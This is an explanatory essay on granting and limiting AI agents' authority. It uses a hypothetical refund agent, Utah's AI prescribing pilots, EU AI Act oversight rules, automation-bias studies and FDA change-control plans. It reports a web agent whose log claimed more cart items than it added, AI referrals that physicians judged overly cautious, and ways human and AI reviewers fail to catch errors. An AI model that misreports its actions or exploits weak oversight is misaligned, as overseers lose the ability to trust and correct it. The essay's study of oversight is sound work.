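A retailer that cares only about its average costs should use the 3.3% estimate, since the cost of errors rises in proportion to the error rate. At that rate, delegation saves about £0.95 a request, or £190 a day on 200 requests for opened goods. If the true rate were 5.2%, the retailer would lose about £110 a day until someone noticed. It can easily afford that risk. The upper figure is a better guide when losses could be severe or hard to reverse.

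The retailer could also extend the trial to get more certainty. If errors continued at the same rate, it would find 18 errors in 600 cases, and the upper figure would fall to 4.4%, just below the threshold. Having staff decide another 300 requests would cost only about £285 in lost savings.

The rule can also help set how much authority to grant. Rearranged, it permits delegation when *L* is less than *c ÷ (p − h)*. With an error rate of 3.3%, the agent could settle requests where a mistake would cost up to about £150. With 5.2%, the limit would be about £63. Both limits depend on the agent being equally accurate on cheap and expensive goods, which the retailer would have to check.

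### Letting authority rise and fall

Once the agent decides alone, the retailer stops learning how accurate the agent is unless staff keep checking some of its decisions. Suppose they check a random 20 of the 200 requests each day, at a cost of £40 a day, and find 12 errors in the first ten days, an error rate of 6%. If the retailer adds these results to the trial, it has 21 errors in 500 cases, and its estimate is only 4.4%. It would keep delegating because the calculation assumes a constant error rate and so gives the old results as much weight as the new ones.

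Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy for changing conditions. At each step an AI system supplies three things: the probabilities it assigns to different states of the world, a recommendation, and its stated confidence. A separate, validated process supplies a second recommendation. The policy then chooses how much weight to give the AI system:

*final decision = weight × AI recommendation + (1 − weight) × reference recommendation*

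If the AI system recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares and the reference process recommends 40%, a weight of 0.25 on the AI system's recommendation leads to 45%. A weight of 0 gives the AI system no authority, and a weight of 1 gives it full authority.

The weight depends partly on a measure that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

*Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + instability) × expected loss*

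Uncertainty ranges from 0, when the organisation is sure which state it is in, to 1, when every state looks equally likely. Instability measures how much the organisation's beliefs have changed since the previous step. Expected loss is the average loss across the possible states, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the retailer loses £1 a request in normal trading and £10 during a wave of organised fraud. Yesterday it put the chance of such a wave at 10%, the same as the day before. Today, after a run of odd claims, it puts the chance at 30%:

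*yesterday: 0.469 × (1 + 0) × 1.90 ≈ 0.9*

*today: 0.881 × (1 + 0.154) × 3.70 ≈ 3.8*

Belief-at-Risk has quadrupled, although normal trading is still the more likely explanation. The policy multiplies Belief-at-Risk by the AI system's weight and by a number for how cautious the organisation is, and treats the result as a penalty. It adds penalties for departing from the reference recommendation and for intervening. It then sets the weight to the value with the best expected results over time, so authority falls when risk rises and recovers as the evidence improves.

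Dixon proved that, under certain assumptions, a higher Belief-at-Risk never increases the best weight. Another proof shows that changing only the AI system's stated confidence does not affect that weight. This follows almost directly from the design, which gives no credit for confidence, but it is a sensible safeguard against an overconfident model.

The main tests simulated investment markets, with 500 runs for each type of AI system:

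| AI system | Annual growth, reference process alone | Annual growth, AI alone | Annual growth, Dixon's policy | Largest fall in value, AI alone | Largest fall in value, Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% | 34.8% | 12.5% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.1% | 9.9% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 14.5% | 10.1% |

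The policy was mainly useful as protection against a fragile AI system. It prevented most of the damage from such a system, though ignoring the system altogether would have worked almost as well. With a perfect AI system, the policy's caution reduced growth by nearly a third.

Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones. The policy scored highest for three of four types of AI system, but a simpler rule scored highest when the AI system was persistently poor. The scoring penalised giving an AI system authority at risky times, which the policy is designed to avoid, so the comparison somewhat favours the policy. On risk-adjusted returns, its average rank was no better than that of a rule based on the AI system's stated confidence.

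Blending two recommendations works for investments but not for refunds, which the retailer either pays or refuses. The retailer could instead use the blending weight as the share of requests the agent settles alone, but the tests don't cover that use.

### Utah's pilot with Nolla Health

A simpler way to adjust authority is to expand it in stages. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, describe four stages. The agent first only advises, and then plans and works jointly with people. In the third stage it carries out limited tasks alone under human review, and in the fourth it works more independently within set policies. They argue that an agent should advance only after demonstrating its reliability. They illustrate this approach with an email agent but don't test it.

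Utah is trying a staged approach to AI prescribing. On 5 October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its app prescribes acne treatments to adults. The app scores a patient's acne from photographs and chooses from eight creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. Utah granted this authority by agreeing not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company, and the agreement has a defined scope and an expiry date.

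For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. The app then issues prescriptions itself, and physicians review all of them afterwards. This second stage runs up to the 500th patient, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). After that, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports weekly sampling, whereas HealthDay reports monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions.

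Suppose physicians found no errors in 100 independent cases. If the app's true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is *(1 − p)¹⁰⁰*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so a higher error rate would probably have produced at least one error. For 500 cases, the same calculation gives an error rate of 0.6%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this rate.

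According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app in Utah's pilot can advance if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it misses no "hard stops", cases in which the patient should not get the drug. If physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%.

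The hard-stop requirement is stricter, but 100 patients may provide little evidence about it, because only the patients who needed to be stopped test it. If ten of them had a condition that ruled out treatment, such as pregnancy, and the app caught all ten, it could still be missing as many as 26% of such cases.

Nolla Health's chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Those cases could justify a much better prior than a flat one, to the extent that they resemble those of the patients who now use the app. The low stakes also support delegation, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. When the loss per error is small, the break-even rule allows a higher error rate.

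The last stage is much less likely to catch uncommon errors. If the app made two harmful errors in a month and physicians reviewed a random 10% of its prescriptions, they would have only a 19% chance of seeing at least one. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the company must also report adverse events within 24 hours. Those reports may reveal some errors that sampling misses.

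### Defining an error in Utah's earlier pilot

Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic shows that the error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Doctronic's AI system has handled prescription renewals since January 2026. In its first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

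The error rate is 9% if every such case counts as an error, which would be too high for most medicines, but it could be far lower if only harmful renewals count. About three months into the pilot, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the risk in the reported disagreements as minor to moderate at most. The best solution is to estimate a separate rate and loss for each kind of error, because a missing blood test and a dangerous drug interaction shouldn't have the same *L*.

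The system also passed 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Overly cautious referrals are errors too, but the state was willing to accept them for now because they take up physicians' time rather than harming patients.

Physicians must review Doctronic's first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug before the system can handle that class alone, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A perfect record over 250 cases would put the error rate for that class below about 1.2%. Reviewing each class separately is better than setting a single total for all medicines, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence that the system will handle antidepressants well.

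### Where the break-even rule fails

A small trial can miss rare, very large losses. Suppose that in one request in 10,000, the agent accepts an opened kettle with damaged wiring when staff would have rejected it. The retailer resells it, someone is hurt, and the retailer pays £50,000. That adds an average of £5 to the cost of every request, far more than the £0.95 that delegation appeared to save. Yet a 300-case trial would have a 97% chance of containing no such request. The retailer would need about 30,000 cases without one to be reasonably sure that the true rate was below one in 10,000.

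Waiting for that many cases is impractical, so the retailer should actively look for dangerous failures. Outside testers did this for Doctronic and identified potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The retailer could also keep electrical goods out of the grant, much as Utah excluded pills from the acne pilot.

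**Errors that occur together.** The calculations above treat each case as independent, but one flaw in an agent can affect many cases. Suppose the 300 trial requests concerned 30 products, with ten requests for each. If the agent misjudges one blender it will probably misjudge others, so ten requests about blenders provide less evidence than ten about different products. With a correlation of 0.2 between requests for the same product, the trial is worth only:

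*300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 107 independent cases*

The upper estimate of the error rate then rises from 5.2% to about 7%.

Correlated mistakes also concentrate the losses. At an error rate of 3.3%, the agent's mistakes on 200 requests a day would normally cost about £530. If fraudsters found a claim that always worked and made all 200 requests on one day, the retailer would lose £16,000. The retailer should therefore base the daily limits in its grant on how much it can afford to lose, not on the average error rate.

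**An earlier version's record may not apply to the current one.** If Nolla Health's app completed 500 cases without an error but switched to a new model after the 400th, only the last 100 would be direct evidence about the current version. The upper estimate of its error rate would rise from 0.6% to 3%, unless the company could show that the earlier results still applied. Michelle Mello of Stanford University, quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier significantly changes an AI system after approval without the same scrutiny.

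A record can also lose value when the system stays the same but its job changes. Nolla Health's adviser hopes to extend the app to patients aged 13 and over, but the pilot covers only adults. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a supply chain and found that greater autonomy helped businesses near the start of the chain and harmed those near its end. A retailer whose agent has done well at ordering from factories should therefore run a new trial before letting it restock shops.

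**Losses that fall on other people.** The retailer's *L* includes only what the retailer loses. If the agent wrongly refuses a £60 refund, the customer loses £60 and the retailer keeps the money. The rule would favour delegation however often the agent wrongly refused refunds, and the retailer would have little reason to improve the agent. Counting the customer's loss in full would correct this, but a company that profits from leaving it out may not include it voluntarily.

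The problem is more serious in medicine. Mello points out in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm caused by its products. If such terms hold up in court, the company saves the cost of a physician's time while patients bear the harm from its mistakes. Utah limits this conflict of interest in the newer pilots by requiring its AI policy office to approve each reduction in oversight. Its agreement with Nolla Health also gives Nolla no protection from liability, as Holland & Knight notes.

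Utah's draft legislation for 2027, which the office published on 24 November, would go further and hold a company responsible as a healthcare provider for its clinical AI, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft distinguishes three kinds of system: those that only assist clinicians, those that act under an approved protocol before a clinician has reviewed the case, and those that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. If it becomes law, a company would bear more of the losses from harm to patients, and would have to consider them when deciding whether to remove a physician from the process.

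## Whether human review keeps decisions under control

An organisation that doesn't trust an AI system to decide alone usually has a person check its work. With approval before each act, the retailer's AI refund agent can't pay a refund until a clerk agrees. With supervision, the agent pays refunds itself while someone watches and can stop it. With review afterwards, staff examine refunds that customers have already received. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop" for much the same arrangements, although a person over the loop also sets the system's objectives.

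Of these arrangements, only approval before each act keeps the decision with the retailer, at least on paper. A supervisor can limit the damage from a faulty agent but has to notice the fault first. A reviewer who finds a bad refund a week later can ask for the money back or have someone change the agent. Utah's acne pilot starts with approval beforehand and later relies on review after the fact.

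### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision, only oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

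- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case
- stop it safely

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

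The 2026 amendment delayed Article 14 and the Act's other high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The National Law Review reports that the original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026.

The retailer probably wouldn't have to comply. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, treat refund agents as high-risk only if they feed into credit or insurance decisions. A bank's lending agent would be covered, but the bank could still give its reviewers too little time. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say responsibility for automation bias is split unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets, and Article 14 sets no minimum time per case.

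### One hundred hours of review a day

Checking all 2,000 of a day's refund requests at three minutes each takes 100 hours. If a full-time clerk works 7.5 hours a day, the retailer needs about 13 people who do nothing else. Each clerk adds 13.5 seconds to the time available for each request. With a smaller team, the retailer has to cut either the time per request or the number of requests it checks:

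| Full-time clerks | Time per request if they check all 2,000 | Requests they can check at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 minutes 56 seconds | 1,950 |
| 5 | 68 seconds | 750 |
| 2 | 27 seconds | 300 |
| 1 | 14 seconds | 150 |

A clerk can read the complaint, open the order and look at the photographs in three minutes, but she can probably read only the agent's summary in 27 seconds. A manager is likely to prefer quick checks to a backlog, because customers complain about a backlog and nobody outside the team sees how long a check took.

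Time pressure may not make clerks trust the agent more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes the research on time pressure and automation bias as inconsistent, perhaps because the effect depends on the task. But clerks who distrust the agent still can't check orders they don't have time to open.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why an overloaded superior approves almost everything. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she won't want to if he knows much more than she does and their aims are similar enough, because anything she chose without information would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority over the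 decision.

In their model, the superior learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and otherwise approves whatever the subordinate suggests. He has something to suggest with probability *e*. His preferred choice gives her, on average, a share *α* of her best possible result. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect this share of that result:

*E + (1 − E) × e × α*

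Suppose two clerks must approve all 2,000 requests. They have time to investigate 300, so *E* is 0.15. The agent always has a recommendation, so *e* is 1, and its choices are worth 96% as much to the retailer as the best ones. The expected result is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.96, or about 97% of the best possible. The retailer would have little reason to complain, yet the agent has real authority over 85% of refunds. The clerks are behaving sensibly, so telling them to be more careful would achieve little.

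Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in this loss of control, since subordinates show more initiative when they don't expect to be overruled. The refund agent doesn't work harder when its reviewers are busy, so the retailer loses control without gaining initiative.

A reviewer with plenty of time can still lose real authority if everything she knows about a case comes from the agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web. One task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added, but the cart contained two. *The Great Power Shift*, produced by MIT Sloan Management Review with the IT company TCS, similarly argues that power moves towards whoever designs the choices managers see.

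### Experiments on automation bias

People also accept wrong advice when they can check it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

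Half of the doctors received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, so the gap on the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large.

In a different test, soldiers in training switched to an AI system's wrong answers less often than the public did. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After answering, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The cadets switched to an AI system's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.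 In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

The difference remained after adjustment for performance in practice rounds. But the public had taken the test three years before the cadets, and Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved that training caused the difference. Both groups also failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which could reflect distrust of the AI, confidence in their own first answers, or both. A clerk who made the same mistake would refuse refunds that the agent was right to recommend.

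The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If a reviewer has to fill in a form to refuse a refund but can approve it with one click, the retailer should expect too many approvals.

An agent that is usually right may be especially hard to review. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

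However, laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no expertise or stake. The evidence for bias was much weaker or absent when experts did their own kind of work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on oversight for being either conceptual or based on artificial tasks.

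### Green's critique and later evidence

Governments were relying on human review well before most of these experiments. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies ask, and the promise of oversight lets agencies and vendors use faulty algorithms while avoiding accountability for the harm. Green proposed that an agency must first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

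Later research has largely supported Green's view of people's limits. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that the losses came mainly from decision tasks. In one example it gives, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, puts the average shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

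Comparing a human-AI pair with the better of the two working alone sets a demanding standard, since the pair in that example still beat people alone by 14 points. These studies also measure performance, but an organisation may want a reviewer for another reason, such as stopping an agent from inventing a policy on opened headphones.

The best evidence against Green's pessimism is *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial of child protection decisions in an American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and for some families they could also see an algorithm's risk score from 1 to 20. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm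 would have done alone, but they could not test this with an algorithm-only group for legal and practical reasons.

The algorithm used only past records, while the social workers also had details of the current allegation and discussed each case together. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the social workers kept real authority because they had information of their own. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary has no independent information and so does not keep real authority.

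### Sending fewer cases to reviewers

The retailer can spend three minutes on each review if it reviews fewer cases. Under selective escalation, the agent sends the clerks only the cases it is unsure about or that meet a trigger in its grant of authority. If it escalates 200 of the 2,000 daily requests, two clerks need ten hours in total to review them. That leaves five hours, enough to check a random 100 of the other 1,800.

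*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a form of selective escalation by giving people the 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model had answered 76 of them wrongly, so its low confidence was a useful sign that it needed help. But one form of assistance, which showed people the model's answers, raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right and had no statistically significant effect where it was wrong. The retailer's clerks might therefore do better to judge an escalated refund before seeing the agent's recommendation.

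Selective escalation misses mistakes that the agent makes confidently, and an update can reduce the number of escalated cases without anyone deciding to. Random checks help with both problems. If 2% of the other 1,800 daily requests contain mistakes, clerks who check 100 of them at random will find only about two of the 36 mistakes, which leaves most of the affected customers unprotected. But after ten days and 1,000 checks, the clerks could estimate the error rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. None of the experiments described here tested such checks, but the statistics behind them are well established.

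### Giving reviewers better evidence

Researchers have tested giving reviewers better evidence more thoroughly, with mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that shows what a task requires and what the agent has assumed. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by calling the agent's process "reasonable". *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

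*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Reviewers used an AI assistant to check legal requirements in cases where a court may rule against a defendant who hasn't responded. They caught most of its mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than the mistakes they accepted hurt them.

The clearest success came from warning reviewers about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had AI training, also put errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for three of six cases. One group was told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and saw a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw neither (95% confidence interval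 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light only as a pair, so either might account for most of the gain.

### Review by other AI systems

An AI reviewer could examine all 2,000 requests at little cost. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that a language model's ratings of answers to surgical patients' questions came close to physicians' ratings. The paper warns that such reviewers may be less reliable on subjective or safety-sensitive judgements, and that one AI system may repeat another's errors.

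Shared errors can undo most of the benefit. Suppose the refund agent makes 80 mistakes a day and an AI reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes it is able to recognise. If it can recognise all 80, eight get through. If it has the same blind spot as the agent for half of them, 44 get through:

*40 + 40 × 0.10 = 44*

Using models from different families, as the traffic light did, should reduce the overlap but can't be relied on to remove it. Agreement between AI systems can also mislead people who see it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams that had started with the right one abandoned it more than 10% of the time. When one AI system confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take correct advice from a second system 64.5% of the time. AI review is therefore more useful for deciding which cases need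 a person's full three minutes than for justifying skipping the person altogether.

### Measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes

The retailer can't tell from its procedures whether review works. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify AI agents for deployment, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or explicitly assume. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at how often reviewers reject or correct an AI system's output, why they do so, and how long they take. It adds that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight.

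An experiment with planted errors shows why. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If the retailer's clerks performed equally well on 2,000 requests with 80 mistakes, they would produce:

*80 × 0.44 ≈ 35 mistakes caught*

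*1,920 × 0.10 = 192 false alarms*

If the clerks acted on every suspicion, they would override 11% of the agent's decisions. That might look like vigilance, but about 85% of those overrides would be wrong, and 45 mistakes would still get through. The retailer could plant errors by adding a few requests with known answers to the clerks' queue each week. It would then learn how many mistakes the clerks catch and how often they overrule the agent without good reason.

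### Keeping reviewers able to do the work

To prevent the loss of skills that Singapore's framework warns about, Tomašev and colleagues propose occasionally giving people tasks that AI could do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*. They also warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has no real control over a decision and is there mainly to take the blame. Their proposal to assign such tasks is untested. The nearest evidence is about training in AI rather than practice at the job itself, and the doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of that training.

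The retailer could use its random checks to give clerks practice. Clerks would decide those 100 requests a day without seeing the agent's answers, and someone would then compare the two sets of decisions. This would take a third of two clerks' time, and it would measure the agent's error rate without the agent's advice influencing the clerks.

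## Keeping authority valid while a system learns

Random checks can show how accurate the retailer's AI refund agent is this week, but the finance director granted its authority based on tests from months ago. If the agent has changed since then, those tests describe an earlier version that is no longer in use. Nobody has asked the finance director whether the current version should have the same authority, though the director might agree to it.

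### What deployed systems learn after release

Strictly speaking, most language models in use don't learn from their users. Developers freeze a model's weights before release, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, so praising a chatbot for a good answer doesn't change the model. Freezing the weights avoids two problems. Training on new material tends to overwrite what a model already knows, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, and users could deliberately teach a model to behave badly if it learned from them.

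Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, complains that AI companies waste their most valuable data because nothing a model encounters at work updates its weights. Both articles predate the models released this autumn, so some newer systems may work differently.

Researchers are already designing systems that learn after deployment. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights during use, while the main model stays frozen. Agents that revise their own prompts and memory may go further. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) mentions a method that trains the resulting behaviour into the model's weights, so behaviour that was first recorded in a readable note can end up in a form nobody can read.

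For now, an agent like the retailer's changes mainly when its notes, instructions or tools change, or when its supplier releases a new model. This makes the retailer's job easier, because staff can save the notes and compare them with last month's. They can easily spot a note such as "£15 usually settles a late delivery", but it is much harder to predict how 3,000 notes will together affect a decision.

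### Why an approval goes out of date

Some drift comes from changes outside the agent. If the retailer begins selling furniture, or fraudsters invent a new story about lost parcels, an unchanged agent may make more mistakes than it did in its trial.

An agent's own decisions can also distort what it learns. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 40 customers a day and wrongly pays another 40. Half of the wrongly refused customers complain, so staff learn of 20 wrong refusals. Nobody complains about receiving money, and staff check only 5% of payments, so they find about two wrong payments. The known errors the agent learns from would therefore make it look far too strict, although it makes both kinds of error equally often.

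Accumulated memory can change an agent's behaviour without anyone releasing a new version. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority wants agents' memory kept separate between users and purposes, and kept only for a strictly limited time. They point out that such memory would also be easier to audit for drift. The retailer could delete every note after 90 days unless a member of staff chose to keep it.

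Even a well-tested update can cause mistakes if users don't understand what changed. Joshua Hatherley coined the term "update opacity" in 2025 for cases where expert users can't tell why a new version gives a different answer to the same input. Suppose clerks have learned that the agent is too strict about late parcels, so they usually overrule its refusals. If an update fixes the fault and nobody tells them, they will keep overruling refusals that are now correct.

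Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, identify three ways this happens. Perhaps nobody recorded what changed, users can't get the record in time, or it is too technical to help them. Announcing every update would overload people, so they propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose, and to whom. The clerks might hear about any update that changes how the agent treats late parcels, while the finance director hears only when total payments change. Ferrario and Hatherley's own example is medical. Choosing good thresholds is likely to be the hard part.

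### An approval rate that rises half a point a week

When the finance director approved the refund agent, it paid 60% of the 2,000 requests it received each day. Suppose that share then rises by half a percentage point a week. The average refund is £50.

| Week | Approval rate | Change from previous week | Change from authorised baseline | Refunds paid per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – | – | £60,000 |
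| 4 | 62% | 0.5 points | 2 points | £62,000 |
| 5 | 62.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | £62,500 |
| 26 | 73% | 0.5 points | 13 points | £73,000 |

An alarm set to sound when the rate rises more than 2 points above the previous week's never sounds, but one set to sound when it rises more than 2 points above the rate the finance director authorised sounds in week 5. By the end of that week the retailer has paid £52,500 more than it would have at 60%, and by the end of week 26 about £1.2 million more.

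The other limits in the grant don't help. Every refund is under £200, and daily payments don't exceed the £75,000 limit until week 31. The share of requests the agent passes to staff may not have changed.

With 14,000 requests a week, the standard error of the approval rate is about 0.4 points, so chance alone would rarely set off the second alarm. But the rise might still be legitimate. If the retailer had sold a batch of coats with faulty zips, more customers would deserve refunds. The alarm shows only that the agent's behaviour no longer matches what the finance director approved, so someone has to find out why.

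Helm and colleagues' control charts involved the same choice between a fixed and a moving baseline. A reasonable compromise is to move the baseline only when a person re-authorises the agent. The retailer then pays for an occasional unnecessary review, which costs much less than £1.2 million.

However, a manager could approve the same drift a little at a time. If she accepted 62.5% as the new baseline in week 5, the alarm would next sound in week 10, at 65%. By week 25 she would have approved a rate of 72.5%, in five steps of only 2.5 points each. Each review should therefore show the change since the original grant as well as since the last approval.

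### Approving changes in advance at the FDA

American regulators already require something similar for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer must normally get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the agency approves specified future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can make them without applying again.

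The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The 2024 edition describes each part in detail.

**Permitted changes.** The manufacturer lists a few specific changes that it can test and explains the reason for each. The plan states how often updates will happen, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every device will get the same update. The agency suggests limiting how much automatic updates can change.

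**Test protocol.** The manufacturer describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It must keep the test data separate from the training data and set the pass mark in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which would expose a series of small approved changes that add up to a large one. If a change fails testing and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, it records the failure and doesn't release the change.

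In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Two changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. For example, if the retailer made its agent quicker to accept photographs as proof, and separately stopped requiring customers to return cheap items, a fraudster could get a refund using a photograph of someone else's coat.

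One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles an authority-altering change. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the software still detects almost as many real emergencies. After retraining, the software is as accurate as before, but it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but the plan doesn't cover it, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation even though accuracy hasn't fallen.

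A test that checked only for declining accuracy would have passed the new version. The retailer's plan for monthly retraining should similarly list what the agent may get better at, such as spotting false claims, and exclude any new kind of decision.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Researchers found them for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Only 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including a plan for notifying users. The researchers call this a missed opportunity and say the barriers are unknown. Some manufacturers may not expect to change their devices much. Regulators elsewhere are still interested, and in August an international forum finalised principles for adopting such plans (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles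 for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

FDA approval covers only a device's safety and effectiveness, so a hospital still has to decide how much its staff may leave to the software.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

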